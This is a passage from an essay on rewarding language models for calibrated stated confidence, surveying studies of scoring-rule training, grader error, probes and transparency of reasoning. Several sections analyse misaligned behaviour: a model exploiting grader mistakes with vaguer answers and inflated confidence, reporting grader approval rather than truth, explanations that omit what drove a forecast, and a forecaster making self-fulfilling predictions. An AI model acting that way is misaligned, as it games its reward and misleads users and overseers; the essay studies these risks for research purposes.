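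Apart from the forecasting model, the models in these experiments had 3 to 9 billion parameters. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect their method to work equally well on larger models but lacked the computing power to test this. The graders mostly compared short answers with a reference or, for code, ran tests, so there is little evidence about advice, essays or other long responses that may be partly right.

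None of these studies trained a frontier model. In January 2026, Wu and colleagues found that, of the large commercial models they tested, only OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini were clearly more accurate on BeyondAIME when they stated higher confidence. A scoring reward could produce this pattern, but other kinds of training could too, so the comparison doesn't show which methods OpenAI used.

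## What a scoring-rule reward secures about honesty, and what it does not

*Truthful AI* (Evans and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means saying only what one believes. A deluded system can therefore be honest and still be wrong about almost everything. A scoring-rule reward compares a model's stated confidence with a grader's verdict, not with the truth itself or the model's belief. How far the reward promotes truthfulness or honesty depends on how accurate the verdicts are and on what inside the network produces the stated confidence.

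### The exact guarantee

Suppose a model states confidence q in every case that looks the same to it, and the grader marks a share r of those answers right. The average reward under RLCR is then

r² − (q − r)².

This is the earlier formula with the chance of being right replaced by the chance of being marked right. The best report is q = r, and for a fixed answer the same holds under any strictly proper rule:

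at the optimum, stated confidence = the chance that the grader will mark the answer right, given the information the model uses in stating it.

The published proofs all have this form. Bani-Harouni and colleagues write theirs in terms of a "judging function". Tan and colleagues treat the reward as a formula applied to an evaluator's output and assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers.

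Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe the target as the likelihood of a correct answer given the model's internal knowledge, but a model may not use all the information it stores when it states its confidence. For example, it may store a fact that contradicts its answer and not use it. If the grader accepts 40% of the model's answers to similar-looking questions, 40% is the best confidence it can state without that fact. Using the fact would lower the stated confidence and increase the reward, but training may never produce that improvement.

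Trained models often fall short of the optimum in this way. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that after training with calibration rewards, average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, although accuracy was 39.1% lower. It explains that models tend to state the same few confidence values before this training, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce values that the model sometimes produces. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that models trained with RLCR and DCPO mostly stated a few values, and gave the same ones to right and wrong answers.

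### What the reward does secure

A strictly proper reward favours models that use more of what they can find out. Suppose a model has been stating r for a group of questions and then learns to use a clue that splits them into subgroups, with chances r′ that average to r. Under RLCR an honest report earns the square of the chance, so the average reward rises by

average of (r′)² − r² = average of (r′ − r)².

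This is never negative, and it is zero only if the clue makes no difference. In the earlier example of famous and obscure people, it is 0.04, the improvement in the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17.

The reward also penalizes bluffing. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the grader is accurate, claiming 95% lowers the average reward by 0.35² ≈ 0.12 compared with claiming 60%. A correctness-only reward is the same for both claims, and a reward model that gives higher scores to confident wording rewards the bluff more. Claiming 25% understates confidence by the same 35 points and loses just as much.

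Finally, outsiders can test the trained model's stated confidence. Of 100 independent answers given with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right, with a standard error of three. If only 70 are right, the model is clearly overconfident, and outsiders can show this without access to its internals or the developer's cooperation. Slighter overconfidence takes more data to detect. An accuracy of 85% would be less than two standard errors from 90% with 100 answers, but more than three with 400. A phrase like "I'm fairly sure" can't be tested this way until people agree on what probability it means.

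This test doesn't depend on whether the model believes anything. *Truthful AI* notes that it is unclear whether language models have beliefs, so a standard based on the accuracy of statements is easier to apply than one based on sincerity.

### When the grader is wrong

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the grader accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The chance that it accepts this answer is

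0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65,

so the model earns most by stating 65%. Other chances shift as follows.

| Chance that the answer is right | Confidence with the highest reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 42.5% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 95% |

This grader trains the model to overstate its confidence in weak answers and understate it in strong ones. A model with conclusive evidence that its answer is wrong maximizes its expected reward by stating 20%. Anyone who knows the grader's two acceptance rates can recover the model's actual confidence by subtracting 0.20 from the stated figure and dividing the result by 0.75, which turns 65% back into 60%.

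The correction works only if the grader's error rates are the same for every kind of answer. The word-overlap grader used by Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepts any answer that scores above 0.5. It accepts "World War I" for "World War II", because two of the three words match and the score is 0.67, but rejects a wrong answer that shares no words with the right one. Damani and colleagues required an exact match on HotpotQA, which rarely accepts a wrong answer but rejects right ones in an unexpected wording. A model that learns where its grader makes mistakes will become more confident in wrong answers the grader tends to accept and less confident in right answers it tends to reject.

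If training also covers the choice of answer, as in RLCR, the model can exploit the grader's mistakes. Suppose it could replace the answer above with a vaguer one that is right only 50% of the time. The grader accepts 98% of the vague answers that are right and half of those that are wrong, so the chance of acceptance is 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74. The average reward is 0.74² = 0.55, compared with 0.65² = 0.42 for the better answer. The model would then give the worse answer and overstate its chance of being right by 24 points. Neither RLCR's bonus for right answers nor any other protection against deliberate wrong answers prevents this, because the grader counts the vague answer as a success.

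A developer who measures calibration with the same grader would find this model perfectly calibrated. Someone would have to grade a sample of the answers more carefully to detect the problem. Replacing string matching with a language model as grader avoids many errors caused by differences in wording, but it can introduce others, such as accepting false answers that sound plausible.

### Whether there is a belief to report

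In the classical theory, forecasters already have a belief, and the scoring rule gives them a reason to state it. Training doesn't require the network to have a belief already. It changes the network until the stated probabilities fit the grader's verdicts, and a network could achieve that fairly well just by recognising types of question and recalling its past accuracy on each. A good score is therefore not evidence that a stated probability expresses a belief. To find out whether it does, researchers compare it with something else in the model.

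How often a model gives the same answer when asked again is one possible measure of its belief in that answer, but a poor one after reinforcement learning. A model fully trained with RLCR would repeat one answer every time, even while honestly stating 50% confidence in it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses this measure to define faithfulness, calling a response faithful if the decisiveness of its wording matches the consistency of the model's answers. Current leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale that averages this match over all levels of confidence, which the paper describes as weak alignment.

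A probe uses a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) to predict whether the model's answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compared probes with models' stated confidence on questions about news events. It tested two general models and Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developer had trained with reinforcement learning to make forecasts.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
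|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

In the general models, the probes recovered information that the stated confidence didn't convey, although for GLM-4.7-Flash their advantage in AUROC was no longer statistically clear after the researchers removed responses whose reasoning revealed the answer. In the forecaster, the stated confidence ranked answers as well as the probe did, and only its values needed relabelling.

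The same researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, which rewards stated confidence, and tested it on competition mathematics. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, while the best of the other measures reached 0.87. The stated confidence therefore still left out some usable information after training, though it had slightly lower calibration error than the probe once the researchers had relabelled the stated values. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes consistently beat stated confidence in three subject areas, and that probes were better calibrated when they read the network after it had produced a solution than before.

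Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, conclude that models have internal information about when they are likely to be wrong, but their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. They studied three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction in the activations had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts. Another direction tracked the model's stated confidence, and the two were almost perpendicular. When the model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same response, the two directions opposed each other.

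Miao and Ungar read the accuracy signal in one pass and used it to adjust the network's activations in another, while the model stated its confidence. Calibration improved by a factor of 4 to 7. This is stronger evidence of a gap between the accuracy signal and stated confidence than their perpendicular directions are, because quantities with perpendicular directions can still be correlated, as height and weight are when plotted on perpendicular axes.

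It is less clear that the accuracy signal is specific to the model being probed. A probe learns from marked answers, so it can succeed by detecting which questions are hard for models in general. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by predicting one model's success from a different model's activations on the same question. Over whole datasets, these probes did about as well as probes of the model itself. The models succeeded or failed together on 75% to 80% of the questions, so the researchers then looked only at the questions where the models differed. On those, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

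The advantage on facts is plausible, because what one model happens to remember isn't visible in another. The result on mathematics is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had worked on the problem, and so couldn't detect errors in its solution. Still, the study shows that much of what looks like self-knowledge is general knowledge about which questions are hard. Other tests of introspection suggest the same. In the tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined, a simple probe of the input text did as well as the model's own reports, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

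Experiments that change the activations give a better reason to think that stated confidence reflects a model's assessment of its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that Gemma 3 27B formed this assessment at the token immediately after the answer and retrieved it when it later stated its confidence. The researchers took the activations at that token from a question on which the model had stated low confidence and put them into a run in which it had stated high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in that run stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence runs had no such effect, so the activations carried information about the level of confidence and not just the content of the answer.

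This internal state also seems to guide what models do, which is part of what people mean by belief. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that activations just before the answer predicted both stated confidence and a confidence measure based on token probabilities, each partly independently of the other. Those two measures accounted for the decision to abstain, and further information about whether the answer was right did not improve the prediction. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), earlier work found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by an answer than of whether the answer was right. A person who was sincerely but mistakenly confident would show the same pattern.

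Training with a scoring rule appears to build on this state. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the RLCR reward on factual questions and reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.05. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%. The trained model's Brier score was 0.166, well below the 0.23 it would have got by stating its average accuracy every time. Its internal representations changed little, and most of the change was in the last layers, where right and wrong answers had both led to high confidence and now led to different levels. They conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal the network already had.

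So the stated confidence isn't arbitrary, but researchers haven't identified a single quantity in the network as the belief it should match. *Not One Belief* fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answer and tracked the probe's output after the user's next message. The output moved with whichever answer the model kept, so the probe can't serve as a fixed record of the model's belief. A developer can at most measure how much better a probe predicts success than the stated confidence does. A large difference shows that the model could report more than it does, but a small one doesn't prove that the stated confidence is honest.

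### What the score leaves out

The confidence reward applies only to the number a model gives for its confidence in an answer. Users also read the explanation, and a model can give an accurate number while misdescribing how it arrived at it. RLCR favours written analyses of uncertainty that lead to accurate confidence figures, but it doesn't check whether the reasons given are the real ones.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested how well the written reasoning of Eternis-Forecaster 8B reflected the evidence behind its forecasts. In each of 1,303 cases, the researchers removed one news article from the prompt. The stated probability moved by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs with the same prompt, so a reader comparing the explanations would not have learned that the article mattered. The 23% figure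 is uncertain because each probability was an average of only three responses and the researchers compared the texts by shared words and character sequences.

The model's explanations were more transparent about evidence that the researchers added. When they inserted a misleading article, the model changed its forecast and cited the article on 81% of questions, and changed its forecast without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. Being misled so often doesn't reflect well on its judgement, but readers could see from its explanations where the error came from.

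In a larger model from the same developer, with 32 billion parameters, the written reasoning may contribute little. When the researchers forced the model to answer immediately, it stated nearly the same confidence as it did after reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions, and gave the same answer on 67% of them. If so, checking each step of the reasoning would tell a user little about where the 70% came from.

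Omissions are harder to score. Suppose a user asks whether a medicine has been approved, and the model answers "Yes, in 2019" with 97% confidence. The answer is right and the confidence justified, but the model doesn't mention that regulators withdrew the approval last year. A grader with the reference answer "yes" still gives this response almost full marks. *Truthful AI* discusses such true but misleading statements.

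Developers can extend the score to more of the response. Tan and colleagues cite a method in which the model gives a confidence after each sentence and the log score is applied to each one. This covers false claims but still not omissions, and it brings back the problem of answer choice. If the reward is only the log score, a model can avoid losses by filling its response with obvious statements, each given 99% confidence. Developers would also need to reward useful content, and a grader would have to judge what is useful.

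### Questions nobody can grade

Some questions will never have an answer key, such as whether a war would have happened under a different leader. Others have an answer that no available grader can find, such as whether a plan will still look wise in fifty years or whether a proof too long for anyone to check contains an error. No reward can score confidence on these questions during training, so honest confidence on them has to carry over from gradable questions.

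The main argument for expecting this is that a network probably learns one way of stating confidence rather than a new one for each topic. Miao and Ungar offer some support. Using only mathematics problems, they found a change to the activations that raises or lowers stated confidence. Applied to Llama-3.1-8B, it raised average confidence from 19% to 76% on general-knowledge questions and from 22% to 76% on questions about misconceptions. The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, where confidence on general-knowledge questions rose only from 64% to 69%. If training mainly improves how a model turns an internal assessment into a stated figure, as Guo, Gu and colleagues suggest, the improvement should apply wherever the model makes such an assessment, whether or not anyone can grade it.

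A second reason for hope is that honest habits learned on one set of examples can affect behaviour on others. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested ways of making models honest in varied situations where the models said things they believed to be false. Fine-tuning on general examples of not deceiving was among the best techniques. But that training taught honesty directly, while a scoring rule rewards agreement with a grader.

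Honesty learned in training may not carry over to other questions, because different habits can earn the same reward. A model might estimate whether its answer is true, estimate whether a grader would accept it, or recognise the type of question and recall how well it usually does. Where the answer key is accurate, the first two habits produce the same figures, and the third may come close. On a disputed historical question, the three figures could be very different. The evidence might support 55%, while graders would accept the answer 85% of the time because most of them probably favour one side, and the model's usual success rate on history questions might be 70%.

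The reward does not favour the first habit over the second. Training might even favour the second, since the reward measures exactly the grader's verdict. The shared mechanism that Miao and Ungar found doesn't settle this, because it could produce any of the three figures.

Experiments can't directly test whether calibration carries over to ungradable questions, because measuring calibration requires known answers. Existing experiments train on one gradable task and test on another, and in most of them calibration was much worse on the new task. Ungradable questions are probably even further from the training data than those new tasks, because they tend to be more contested and their answers don't fit in a few words.

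A developer could get closer by training on questions that a quick grader can mark and testing on ones that need weeks of expert work or that only later events will settle. If calibration held up as grading became harder, that would support the claim that it carries over to questions that nobody grades. Questions on which the quick grader makes predictable mistakes would be especially informative, because a model that estimates whether an answer is true would give different probabilities on them from a model that estimates whether the grader will approve it.

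Follow-up questions can also help when there is no answer key. *Truthful AI* proposes "truthfulness amplification", in which users ask a system about its own statements, such as whether an earlier answer was misleading. If the system answers these simple questions truthfully, its replies can expose problems in answers that nobody can check directly. People can also check whether the model's confidences in competing answers add up to more than 100%. These checks catch careless or inconsistent reporting, but a model that consistently estimated approval rather than truth would pass them. Its answers to the follow-up questions would also depend on the same uncertain carry-over from training.

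I would read the two cases the same way for a human expert with a good record on short factual questions. That record is some evidence about the expert's answers to similar questions, but very little about their answers to contested ones.

### Whether a model would act to raise its score

Proper scoring rules assume that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the assumption fails. A newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10% leads to a 10% chance of a run, so it is accurate, and so are forecasts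 of 60% and 90%. Under the paper's formula, however, a forecast of 100% would frighten enough readers to make the chance 94.6%. Its expected Brier score is 0.054, and lower is better, so it beats the 0.09 for either 10% or 90%. A forecaster who wanted only the best score would therefore forecast a run with certainty and largely cause it. The paper proves that every strictly proper rule has cases in which the best-scoring forecast isn't accurate, even when only one accurate forecast exists. If the forecast has limited influence on a yes-or-no event, a suitable rule can make the inaccuracy as small as desired, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs simple rules that discourage such manipulation in a model with audits.

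A model trained on a score need not be a forecaster of that kind, because training reinforces habits that worked on the training questions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated gradient descent, which treats the current outcome frequencies as fixed at each step, leads to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts. In the bank example, it would settle at 10% or 90%, depending on the starting point, rather than at 100%. Reinforcement learning could discover the 100% forecast by trial and error if the training forecasts reached the bank's customers, but a model trained on past news can't influence what happened. Such training therefore doesn't teach it to manipulate events or, by itself, give it a reason to seek a high score elsewhere. This also weakens the comparison with a human forecaster whose pay depends on the Brier score and who therefore has a reason to be honest about each new forecast.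 A deployed model receives no score and has only its habits from training.
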